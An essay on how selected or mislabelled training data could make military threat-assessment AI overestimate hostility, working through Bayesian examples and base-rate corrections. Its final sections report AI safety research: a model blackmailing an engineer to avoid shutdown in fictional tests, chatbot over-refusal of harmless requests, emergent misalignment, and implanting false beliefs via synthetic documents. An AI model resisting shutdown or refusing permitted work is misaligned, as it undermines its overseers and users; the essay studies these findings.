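The Pentagon's current AI strategy is a six-page memorandum that the Department of War (2026), the renamed Department of Defense, issued in January. In it, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, describes data from "two decades of military and intelligence operations" as one of America's main advantages. He orders military departments to list the data they hold and wants intelligence data opened up in the same way. The Pentagon's AI office can demand data from any part of the department, and an official who refuses must justify the refusal within seven days. (The office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).)

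American forces spent most of those two decades fighting insurgents. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, told DefenseScoop and other outlets that the weapons and systems America needs now are "dramatically different" from those of the war on terror, when the enemy was an irregular army with crude bombs. He was talking about equipment, but the difference also matters for training data. Records of insurgents who were already fighting American troops contain little about how a state behaves when it feels threatened but doesn't want war. Balakrishnan and colleagues report an academic's warning that current AI systems tend to fight the last war they trained on. The memorandum doesn't say whether anyone will use the old data for strategic warning.

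Two of the strategy's seven leading projects come closer to the question of intent. Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation so that the United States stays ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries". Simulations could supply the missing peaceful cases, but only if their designers include opponents who back down or never meant to attack. Project Grant is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Hegseth gives no further explanation. If the idea is to press a rival and interpret its reaction, the project will face the problem Jervis described, because a frightened state and an aggressive one can react similarly to pressure.

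The department also uses language models that it didn't train from scratch. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* announces access for all its personnel to models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for military data. Thunderforge, which the Defense Innovation Unit launched in 2025, is bringing commercial AI into planning for whole theatres of war, according to Granted AI's *Pentagon AI Budget Hits $13 Billion*. These models aren't threat-assessment systems in themselves, but an officer can ask one what a rival intends, and its answer will depend partly on text that its maker collected for other reasons.

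Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them on quiet periods. He orders benchmarks for "model objectivity", but these are meant to address ideological tuning, and a model free of that could still greatly overestimate the chance of an attack. He also wants officials to remove obstacles in testing and certification, and argues that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has already cut back its agency-wide efforts to test and evaluate major weapons systems. Less testing would make a hostile bias in a model harder to find, though it wouldn't cause the bias.

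NATO has its own version of Maven. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that the alliance declared it fully operational in August 2026, after headquarters had used it in exercises to improve situational awareness and the decision-making cycle. Both uses could affect how commanders read a rival's movements, but an outsider can't tell from them whether the system estimates intent or what examples it learned from.

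China's armed forces are also interested in using language models for intelligence work. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's freely downloadable Llama model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions, and they trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The Pentagon's strategy gives no figure that specific, but we can't tell from the number of records what the model was taught about American or Taiwanese intentions. A research paper also doesn't prove that the army uses the chatbot.

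### What stays secret

The public record therefore contains much more about what armies want AI to do than about the examples they train it on. Spahr's account shows clearly that Raven Sentry's developers started from attacks. The evidence for loose labels in Lavender is thinner and contested. The use of worst-case data in the newer American and NATO systems is inferred from the shortage of other data and from how warning agencies have always kept their files. The inference is plausible, but a developer who knew about the problem could have avoided it without outsiders being able to tell. Hegseth's memorandum has a classified annex with further AI projects, which may include a warning model.

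Armies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Spahr expects America's adversaries to trick AI systems and corrupt their data, much as Iraqi insurgents burned tyres to block the view from American aircraft. A rival that knew which signs a model used could hide or fake them. An army would reveal much less by publishing how many quiet periods it had tested a model on and how often the model had raised an alarm during them.

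## How does a selected training set become an assumption of hostility?

Because attacks are rare, even a good warning sign is usually a false alarm. A made-up example shows why, and what happens to a model trained on data that overrepresents attacks.

Suppose states build up forces near a border 1,000 times, and 20 of these build-ups (2 per cent) lead to an attack. Analysts watch for one sign, field hospitals near the front. They see it before 12 of the 20 attacks (60 per cent) and during 98 of the 980 harmless build-ups (10 per cent). So 110 build-ups show the sign, and 12 of those end in an attack. An analyst who sees field hospitals should put the chance of attack at about 11 per cent.

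Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after seeing the sign = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of an attack are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the sign is before attacks than when no attack follows, here 60 per cent divided by 10 per cent, or 6. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 6 to 49, which is again a probability of about 11 per cent. Field hospitals are strong evidence in this example, since they raise the estimate more than fivefold, but an attack is still unlikely because the estimate started at only 2 per cent.

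### Half attacks, half exercises

Now suppose a developer trains a model on 500 build-ups that ended in attacks and 500 that didn't, picked at random from each kind. Field hospitals appear in 300 of the first group and 50 of the second. Since 300 of the 350 training cases with field hospitals ended in attacks, the model gives a new build-up with field hospitals an 86 per cent chance of ending in one. The likelihood ratio is still 6, but the prior odds of an attack are now even instead of 1 to 49.

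The estimate for build-ups without field hospitals is also far too high. Among these build-ups, the training set has 200 attacks and 450 harmless cases, so the model estimates a 31 per cent chance of attack when the right answer is just under 1 per cent. Across the original 1,000 build-ups, its probabilities add up to about 368 expected attacks, but there were 20. In a simple model, an assumption of hostility amounts to rating a build-up with nothing suspicious about it as a serious threat, even though every label is correct and the model has accurately learned how field hospitals relate to attacks.

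The developer could easily miss this error. If she holds back part of her collection for testing, half of the test cases will also be attacks, and about 86 per cent of those with field hospitals will have ended in an attack. The model's stated probabilities will match these frequencies, so it will look perfectly calibrated. Testing whether the model ranks dangerous build-ups above harmless ones would not help either, because it ranks them correctly. Only a test on build-ups in their natural proportions would reveal the error.

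Other kinds of model have the same problem. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes it in decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. If attacks make up a different share of the training set than of real-world cases, the probabilities the tree assigns at the ends of its branches will normally be biased.

### How to correct the proportion

Statisticians have known how to fix this for decades, and political scientists have applied the fix to war. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) assembled a record of every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. The two countries were at war in 1,042 of the 303,814 rows, or 0.34 per cent. Most of the other rows described pairs like Burkina Faso and St Lucia, which have little relationship and so little to fight over. King and Zeng recommended collecting all the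 wars and a small random sample of the peaceful rows, and spending the money saved on better information about each case. They thought researchers would seldom need more than two to five peaceful cases for each war.

So a collection that is half attacks is close to what these statisticians advise, as long as the developer corrects the result. She does this by multiplying the model's odds by the true prior odds divided by the prior odds in the training set. In the example, the model's odds are 6 to 1, the true prior odds are 1 to 49 and the training odds are 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 6 to 49, a probability of 11 per cent. The same correction lowers the 31 per cent estimate for build-ups without field hospitals to 0.9 per cent.

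In logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, the correction changes a single number. The model adds up a score for each case, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The score starts from a constant, called the intercept, and each sign adds or subtracts a fixed amount. King and Zeng's formula subtracts

ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))]

from the intercept, where τ is the true rate of attack and ȳ is the rate in the training set. With τ at 0.02 and ȳ at 0.5, this is ln 49, or about 3.9. Field hospitals add 2.6 to the score before and after the correction, because having too many attacks in the collection distorted only the starting point. (The method is older than the paper. King and Zeng trace it to econometricians and epidemiologists of the 1970s.)

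A developer can instead weight the cases during training, here counting each attack as 0.04 of a case and each harmless build-up as 1.96. Weighting can work better when the sample is large and the model's form is wrong, for example because the model only adds the separate effects of two signs that are stronger evidence in combination.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a formula for correcting the output of any model that produces probabilities, including neural networks. In their medical example, researchers train a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, then use it on a population in which the disease is much rarer. The formula multiplies each label's probability by its new prior divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one.

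Training on attacks in their natural proportion is not automatically safer, because it makes misses more likely. King and Zeng show that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the chance of rare events when the data contain few of them. With thousands of harmless cases, the model can learn how alarming a harmless build-up can look, but a handful of attacks will probably not include the least alarming attack that could happen. The model therefore puts the dividing line too far toward the alarming end. The error in the example would probably be small, but it grows as events become rarer. For one simple kind of model, King and Zeng's rough formula puts the intercept about 0.02 too low with 1,000 cases and a 2 per cent attack rate, while training on a set that is half attacks puts it 3.9 too high.

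If the only fault in a training set is that it contains too many attacks, a competent developer can correct the model with a line of code, and the argument about spirals fails at its second link. An agency could get the same decisions by raising its alarm threshold to match. This correction works only if the developer knows the true rate of attack and the cases within each label are typical of those the model will be used on.

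### When the harmless cases are quiet days

Saerens and colleagues state the second requirement, which is that the developer must choose examples only by their label. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls a change in how common each label is a "prior probability shift" when the cases under each label stay the same. The correction works for that kind of change and can fail for others.

Suppose the developer has no good files on exercises that didn't lead to an attack, so she fills the harmless half of her training set with ordinary days on the border. Field hospitals appear in only 1 per cent of these cases, because armies seldom put them up on ordinary days. The likelihood ratio is now 60, and the model puts the probability of attack at 98 per cent when field hospitals are present. The developer knows that 2 per cent of build-ups lead to attacks and corrects for this properly. Her corrected odds are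 60 to 49, or 55 per cent, but the right answer is still 11 per cent.

The correction can't help because the mistake is now in the weight the model gives to the sign. Most of the difference between an attack and an ordinary day is that an army has gone into the field, which is also true of every exercise. The test results would be misleading too. If the agency raised an alarm whenever field hospitals appeared, the developer would expect false alarms in 1 per cent of harmless cases but would get them in 10 per cent once the system was in use.

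King and Zeng warn about this with an example from medicine. A researcher compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have liver cancer. The patients differ from the sample in more than their cancer, because they also sought care, found the right specialist and had the right tests. King and Zeng suggest drawing the comparison group from people who had the same liver test but didn't have the disease. The military equivalent would be build-ups that worried analysts enough to investigate but ended with the troops going home.

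King and Zeng thought this kind of bias was much easier to avoid in the study of international conflict, because researchers normally have a complete list of cases to sample from. They do have one for pairs of countries, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies, and perhaps nobody inside them, has a complete list of military build-ups that records which ones included field hospitals.

Even if the developer includes exercises, she can do similar damage by compiling her files by working backward from attacks, as the Raven Sentry team did. If analysts search the quiet cases less carefully and miss half of the field hospitals at harmless exercises, the files will show field hospitals at only 5 per cent of those exercises. The ratio then doubles to 12, and the corrected answer rises to 20 per cent.

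The choice of harmless cases can also make a model underestimate the threat. A developer who has read about these problems might use only the most frightening exercises as its harmless cases. If 30 per cent of those had field hospitals, the ratio would fall to 2 and the corrected answer to 4 per cent, well below the true figure.

Medical AI models have failed because of how their training data was selected. *Impact of Case and Control Selection on Training Artificial Intelligence Screening* (Vrudhula, Stern and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to distinguish patients with a heart disease from a comparison group who all had one kind of heart failure. When tested on a hospital's general patients, the model did slightly worse than chance at detecting the disease.

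### When harmless build-ups get a hostile label

Now suppose the developer uses all 1,000 build-ups in their natural proportions, but her cautious labellers mark a tenth of the harmless ones as "attack preparation, not carried out". That adds 98 hostile labels to the 20 correct ones and raises the apparent base rate from 2 per cent to about 12 per cent.

The effect on how the model interprets field hospitals depends on which build-ups the labellers mark as hostile. If they choose more or less at random, about 10 of the 98 will have field hospitals. The training set will then contain 110 build-ups with field hospitals, about 22 of them labelled hostile, so the model will estimate a 20 per cent chance of hostility when field hospitals are present. It will also estimate an 11 per cent chance when they are absent, because many of those build-ups are now labelled hostile too.

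But labellers don't choose at random. They have the same file that the model will have, and they mark a build-up as hostile because something in it looked hostile. In the example, exactly 98 harmless build-ups had field hospitals. If the labellers mark those 98 as hostile, every build-up in the collection with field hospitals will have a hostile label, and the model will learn that field hospitals always mean hostility. It would reproduce the labellers' rule of thumb, so it would score very well on a test set that the same people had labelled.

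Correcting the base rate does little good here. A developer who takes the true rate from her own files will get 12 per cent, which matches the training set, and conclude that she has nothing to correct. If somebody gives her the real figure of 2 per cent, the result depends on how the labellers went wrong. If their errors were random, they blurred the difference between hostile and harmless build-ups, and the corrected estimate falls to about 4 per cent, which is too low. If the labellers marked every build-up that had field hospitals as hostile, the estimate stays at 100 per cent, which no finite correction can lower.

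A developer could easily make this mistake with a public dataset. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers disputes from 1816 to 2014 in which a state threatened, displayed or used force against another. This definition is sensible for studying disputes, and it explicitly includes cases in which nobody fired a shot. But a developer who needs hostile examples might label every entry hostile, which would train the model to put a show of force in the same category as an attack. Some cases may also be in the dataset because of troop movements. If the model uses those movements as an input, it would be predicting the label from the evidence that produced it.

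### Which base rate is the true one?

The 2 per cent figure was invented, and a real developer would have to find the actual one. King and Zeng call this straightforward for international conflict, since researchers can count the wars and the pairs of countries. But that only shows how often two random countries fight, which isn't what a warning agency wants to know.

Rao (2026) argues in *Revenge of the Experts* that the rate for all pairs of countries is almost useless for this purpose because it makes nearly every warning look hysterical. He prefers to start from the crises in the International Crisis Behavior dataset, in which leaders saw a serious threat, had limited time to respond and faced a real possibility of fighting. Of the crises since 1945, 17 per cent reached full-scale war. Among those that began with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation or a show of force,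 about 19 per cent led to serious clashes or full-scale war. About 23 per cent of crises that began with words or with political or economic acts escalated that far, so a mobilisation is a weaker sign of escalation than one might expect.

The choice of comparison changes the answer enormously, even if the field hospitals keep their likelihood ratio of 6:

| Comparison | Starting rate | Estimate after seeing field hospitals |
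|---|---|---|
| Pairs of countries in any year since 1945 (King and Zeng) | 0.34% at war | 2% |
| The invented build-ups | 2% attacked | 11% |
| Crises since 1945 (Rao) | 17% reached full-scale war | 55% |
| Crises that began with a non-violent military move (Rao) | 19% reached serious clashes or war | 58% |

The ratio in the last row probably wouldn't stay at 6, because armies in a crisis are more likely to put up field hospitals whether or not they end up fighting. If field hospitals appeared in 30 per cent of the crises that fizzled out, the ratio would be 2 and the row's estimate would drop to 32 per cent. It would then be harder to say that a model's estimate of 86 per cent is too high but not absurd, as somebody who accepts the row's current figure could.

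A build-up enters the crisis dataset only if it alarmed some government's leaders, so the crisis rate depends partly on how easily leaders are alarmed. Whether Zapad-2025 counts as a crisis or a routine exercise might depend on whether Poland's leaders thought war was a real possibility. An agency that starts with the crisis rate has therefore already judged the situation to be dangerous, which is much of what it wanted to use the software to find out.

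The share of disputes that become wars also changes over time. *Uncertainty*, an online statistics chapter that uses the militarised disputes data, finds that nearly a quarter of new disputes became wars in the worst decade, and a much smaller share in many others. A developer has to decide which decades resemble the present.

She could admit that she doesn't know the base rate. King and Zeng developed a variant of their method for this case, in which the researcher supplies a range for the base rate and gets back a range of probabilities. If between 1 and 5 per cent of build-ups lead to an attack, the field hospitals imply a chance of attack between 6 and 24 per cent. An official may find such a range hard to use.

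Saerens and colleagues offer a way to estimate the rate from new, unlabelled cases. The program starts with the proportion in the training set, corrects the model's outputs accordingly, and averages them to get a new estimate, repeating these steps until the estimate stops changing. On the 1,000 invented build-ups, the estimate would fall from 50 per cent to 37 per cent after one round and eventually to 2 per cent. They tested the method on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of the two classes. When the true rate was 10 per cent, the method's estimate averaged 14.7 per cent, which was close enough to raise the share of correct classifications from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent.

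Attacks are a much harder case. The method infers the attack rate from how often the signs appear, so it is sensitive to small errors about the harmless cases. If it assumed that field hospitals appeared in 10 per cent of harmless build-ups when the true figure was 11, it would estimate an attack rate of 4 per cent, twice the actual rate. Chance alone could produce that one-point error even with data on 1,000 build-ups, and no agency is likely to have that many comparable cases.

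Another option is to leave the base rate out of the software. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), developers commonly do this in speaker verification, where a program checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. They train the program to output a likelihood ratio because they don't know in advance how common true matches will be. A warning model could likewise output that the evidence is six times as common before attacks as at other times, and let officials supply their own estimate of how likely an attack is. That would keep one bias out of the model, but an official who already expects an attack would reintroduce it.

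### Crises that ended without an attack

Labels record outcomes, which depend partly on how the other side responded. Suppose that in 20 of the 980 "harmless" build-ups the state did mean to attack, but gave up when its neighbour reinforced the border. If 12 of those had field hospitals, then 24 of the 110 build-ups with field hospitals, or 22 per cent, involved a real plan to attack, although only 11 per cent ended in an attack. A model trained on outcomes would therefore underestimate the danger, and a government that relaxed because of its low estimates might be attacked by a state that its earlier firmness would have deterred.

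The records could also hide the opposite mistake. Suppose that 5 of the 20 attacks came from frightened states that had no plan to attack until their neighbour's reinforcements convinced them that war was coming. If 3 of those 5 had set up field hospitals as a precaution, only 9 of the 110 build-ups with field hospitals began with a plan to attack, or about 8 per cent.

So the 1,000 files are consistent with a model that is too trusting and with one that is too suspicious. More files of the same kind wouldn't show which it is, because each records only the response the neighbour actually made. Choosing between the two requires an opinion about whether firmness deters or provokes.

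In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) combined 75 years of data on armed conflict and defence budgets and found that increases in spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and led to a small, lasting decline in the long run. This is some evidence against the idea that arming usually provokes a war quickly. But a budget increase is much slower and less alarming than a mobilisation during a crisis, and an average effect of zero could also mean that some build-ups deterred attacks while others provoked them.

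### Why a language model has no intercept to correct

In a logistic regression, the training set's base rate affects only the intercept, so the developer can correct for it by subtracting 3.9 from that one number. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and no single one determines the probability it assigns to a build-up ending in war.

A developer could still apply part of the correction if she fine-tuned a language model to choose between two fixed answers, "attack preparation" and "exercise". She would know the proportion of each in her examples, and she could put the model's probability for each answer into the formula from Saerens and colleagues. But the formula assumes that these probabilities reflect the proportions in her examples, and the model has already learned a great deal about wars and exercises from the text used in its earlier training. That text presumably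 over-represents invasions, as news databases do, but nobody has counted the attacks in it, so the developer has no value of ȳ to put in the formula.

The probabilities may also be inaccurate to begin with. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) note that most existing classifiers, including deep neural networks, are uncalibrated and often overconfident. They write that if a model's probabilities are not reasonably accurate under its training conditions, any adjustment based on them would be "unjustified and not robust". They tested their method on small images, so applying the warning to language models is an inference, though the reasoning doesn't depend on what is being classified.

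Officers are unlikely to ask only questions with two fixed answers. One may ask what Russia is doing near the Polish border, and another whether Russian troops are massing for an attack. The two questions could bring out quite different expectations from the same model, and a correction that suited one would then be wrong for the other. Measuring how much one-sided fine-tuning shifts these expectations requires experiments on trained models.

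The bias could also affect how the model describes the evidence, before it states any probability. It might describe a fuel convoy as "forward logistics for offensive operations", omit that the same convoy comes every second September, and then give a figure of 86 per cent. An analyst could divide the odds by 49 and correct the figure to 11 per cent, but the official would still have read three paragraphs about a rival preparing for war.

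## What have experiments shown about labels, examples and what a model infers?

Most experiments on how selected examples change a model's judgement concern subjects unrelated to war, such as online abuse, dress codes, cancer and chatbot behaviour. But many of the faults that researchers found in their data, or introduced on purpose, could also affect a dataset of military build-ups.

### When a name becomes a warning sign

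In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues studied software that detects abusive comments online. In its training data, words for ethnic, religious and sexual groups appeared much more often in abusive comments than in harmless ones. According to the summary of their work in *SS-BERT* (2021), they believed the software had therefore learned to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse, so it flagged harmless comments that contained them. This can happen even if every label is correct.

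Commercial software had the same fault. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) describes how Google's Perspective API, which The New York Times and other sites used to filter comments, gave higher toxicity scores to comments containing words such as "woman" or "gay". It often blocked members of these groups for mentioning who they were.

A warning model could make this mistake about a country. If its training files contain many reports of Russian troops before attacks and few of Russian troops on routine duty, the model may learn to treat the word "Russian" as a sign of attack. Correcting the base rate wouldn't fix this, because the model would still give the word too much weight. Its assessments of other countries might also be unbiased, so a test that averaged results across all countries could miss the problem.

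Dixon's group responded by adding harmless comments that contained the same words. Later researchers found the bias harder to remove and measure than this suggests. *SS-BERT* cites work showing that BERT, a newer kind of language model, still relied too much on the group words and too little on the words around them. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) avoids a measure associated with Dixon's group because uneven data can distort it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) offers better measures and nearly 2 million labelled comments, 450,000 of which are also labelled with the groups they mention. An intelligence agency is unlikely to have even 450,000 files on military exercises.

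Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Developers test for this with sets of safe but alarming-sounding questions, such as XSTest. A warning model could also react to vocabulary, raising its threat estimate because a routine notice mentions live fire. The comparison is loose because a refusal also reflects the developer's choice about how much risk to accept.

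### What the labellers were asked

The question labellers are asked can also make a model harsher. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used four invented sets of rules, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each set was paired with 2,000 pictures or comments. Every item received two kinds of label, with 20 people giving each kind.

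Some labellers saw a dog, for example, and said whether it had each of three features, such as being large. They didn't know about any rule, but the researchers recorded a violation if a labeller ticked any feature. Other labellers read a rule banning dogs with any of those features and said whether the dog broke it. Logically, both methods should have produced the same number of violations.

The checklist produced more reported violations than direct judgements did. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the checklist group what the labels were about, for instance that the dogs would live in small indoor spaces, didn't remove the gap. Models trained on the checklist labels then wrongly reported violations more often than models trained on direct judgements. The loss of accuracy was about as large as if the researchers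 had added errors to 20 to 40 per cent of the labels.

An agency could label its files either way. It could ask whether a build-up involved field hospitals, extra fuel or mobilised reservists, and record "attack preparation" if any answer was yes. Or it could ask analysts directly whether the state was preparing to attack. The experiment suggests the checklist would produce more hostile labels.

But the result might be reversed for military analysts. Balagopalan and colleagues think that people judging a violation gave the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation could harm someone. An analyst may be more afraid of missing an attack, so the direct question could produce the harsher labels. The researchers also deliberately left out any feature that required a judgement of intent, and they recruited all their labellers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.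 The study is good evidence that the wording of the question affects the labels and then the model, but it doesn't show which wording would make a warning model more suspicious.

### Artificial balance in medicine

Training a model on equal numbers of attacks and exercises should in theory inflate its estimates, and medical data confirm that balancing training data has this effect. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, used the records of 3,369 women with tumours in or near the ovaries, about 20 per cent of whom had cancer. They balanced the training data in three ways: discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones, and using SMOTE, which creates new malignant cases by blending similar real ones. Of the three, SMOTE is the most similar to adding invented attacks to a threat-assessment model's training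 data.

All three methods made the models strongly overestimate the risk of cancer. The reported errors imply that a woman whose true risk was 20 per cent would get an estimate of roughly 50 per cent. The balanced models were no better at ranking dangerous tumours above harmless ones. Treating every patient whose estimate was at least 30 per cent would have done more harm than good by the study's measure.

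The researchers also simulated rarer events, which are closer to attacks in frequency. When the event occurred in only 1 per cent of cases, the typical error after balancing was large enough to turn a true risk of 1 per cent into an estimate of about 48 per cent or more. Adjusting the intercept afterwards reduced the average error almost to zero, as King and Zeng's formula predicts.

The study also shows why developers are tempted to balance their data. Models trained on the real proportions of cancer, with an alarm set to go off at a predicted risk of 50 per cent, caught only about 30 per cent of the cancers. In simulations where only 1 per cent of cases were events, models with the same alarm setting typically caught none of the events. But lowering the alarm threshold worked about as well as balancing, and it left the probabilities accurate.

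Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested only logistic regression, but they expected other methods to have the same problem unless developers recalibrated them. Later medical research is more mixed. A study of deaths after heart surgery, *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, cites work in which resampling seemed to improve how some machine-learning models ranked patients but often left them overpredicting the event. It also cites a review that found the effects depended on method and context.

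Developers can also balance their data by redefining the event, and *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* cites research in which this produced better-calibrated models. A warning agency might, for example, predict "serious clash" instead of "invasion". Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, officials would have to remember that a 30 per cent forecast was for a clash, not an invasion.

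### Narrow training with wide effects

If a model only rates military build-ups, its errors are limited to those ratings. But an officer might use one language model to assess a rival's troop movements, summarise the rival's diplomatic messages and suggest a reply, so it matters how much fine-tuning the model for one task changes how it does the others.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models they had fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect, which they found by accident, became known as emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

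Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of threat assessment, because the training examples were harmless. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use. The model then behaved like someone from the 19th century on other subjects too, according to Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, who add that the original study found a much weaker effect in models whose weights are public. (Clarke and colleagues' own experiments show that adding clean data doesn't always dilute a harmful influence, and can strengthen it.)

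One explanation is that the model adopts the character of someone who would give the answers in its training examples. If so, training a model on thousands of intelligence reports with an alarmed tone might make it write like an alarmed analyst on any subject.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They tested 12 combinations of model and harmful training data on 822 everyday questions. Before training, they used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each question was to the training examples. Questions closer to the examples tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They also rewrote the training examples, turning medical advice into code and code into advice while keeping the content. This roughly halved the misalignment. Another AI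 model scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with human readers' scores, but the link between similarity and harm appeared in all 12 combinations.

Other work from 2026 also finds that the effect is real but patchy:

- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models affected more. Stopping the training early usually avoided it and kept over 90 per cent of the performance on the intended task.
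- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and thirteen sets of training data, and finds no clear link with size. Models with similar overall scores could behave badly in quite different ways.
- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an apparent cure that needed only a few good examples. It turned out to depend largely on the length of the answers, and when the researchers evened out the lengths, models became misaligned again.
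- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, find that the effect is broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will change.

If the effect is strongest on questions that resemble the training data, it would distort a warning model's answers about new military build-ups more than its help with a budget. Build-ups are what its training files describe and what officers will mostly ask about. The argument about spirals therefore requires only a bias about troops near borders, which general tests of the model's behaviour probably wouldn't find. Broad generalisation would make matters worse by spreading the suspicion to diplomatic messages, including offers to negotiate.

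### What models absorb from documents

A model can also pick up expectations from text that contains no questions or answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. It compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most of the discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent invented articles, stories and lectures, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

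Each model then faced thousands of situations with a choice between a good action and a bad one. The researchers had written invented documents about some of these situations but not about others. The models chose the bad action this often:

| Training text | Situations in the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
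| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The extra bad examples had surprisingly little effect, and none in situations the documents hadn't covered. This is evidence against the idea that a small amount of worst-case text makes a model generally suspicious. One possible reason is that the web already contains so many stories about dangerous AI that a few more hardly matter. The same could be true of stories about war. If so, worst-case training data would add little hostility to a language model, but only because the model had already learned plenty from the web.

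The good examples had a much larger effect. Many described an AI that considered doing something harmful and then decided against it. Warning archives tend to lack the military equivalent, which would be a file on a state that masses troops, seems about to attack and then sends them home.

Invented documents also generally changed the models more when the researchers added them near the end of this first stage of training. After later safety training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout behaved better than the ordinary one, but some models that had seen them late still behaved worse. An agency's fine-tuning would come even later, so the small effect in the table may be a poor guide to how its files would affect a model.

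These were small models by current standards, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each. The questions were also about how an AI should act. A model might learn from stories how an assistant behaves without changing its assessments of Russia's intentions.

Experiments on implanted beliefs come closer to that second question. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and scripts that all assume some claim is true, then train another model on them. The trained model then answers as though the claim were true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents for each claim and finds that the resulting beliefs stand up to argument better than those created by putting the claim in the model's instructions.

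According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), such documents work best when they agree with one another and clearly reinforce the same background story. Realism matters much less. Replacing invented people and institutions with well-known ones, or removing all signs of authority, made little difference to what the model believed.

A library of staff exercises in which the same country always attacks would also be consistent and repetitive. Human analysts know that an exercise script is not evidence about the real country, but a model trained on the scripts may not separate the scripted country from the real one. This is an inference, because the researchers wrote their documents specifically to implant a belief, and an exercise library would be less uniform.

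An agency also can't predict the result from its own files alone. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. So the same intelligence files might make one commercial model suspicious and leave another almost unchanged. The agency would have to test again whenever it switched models.

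### When a lesson doesn't carry over

Researchers who try to improve a model often have the opposite problem, because the model applies what it learns too narrowly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional tests, including one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in situations like the test. This cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1 per cent. However, training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit.

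Another set of conversations dealt with a different problem, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This set was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest one, but it improved the test results just as much and did better on a broader assessment. In another experiment, documents about Claude's principles, combined with stories about admirable AI, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

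Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that a recent Claude model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If warning models develop in the same way, reading a model's explanation will help analysts less in understanding why it gave a high estimate.

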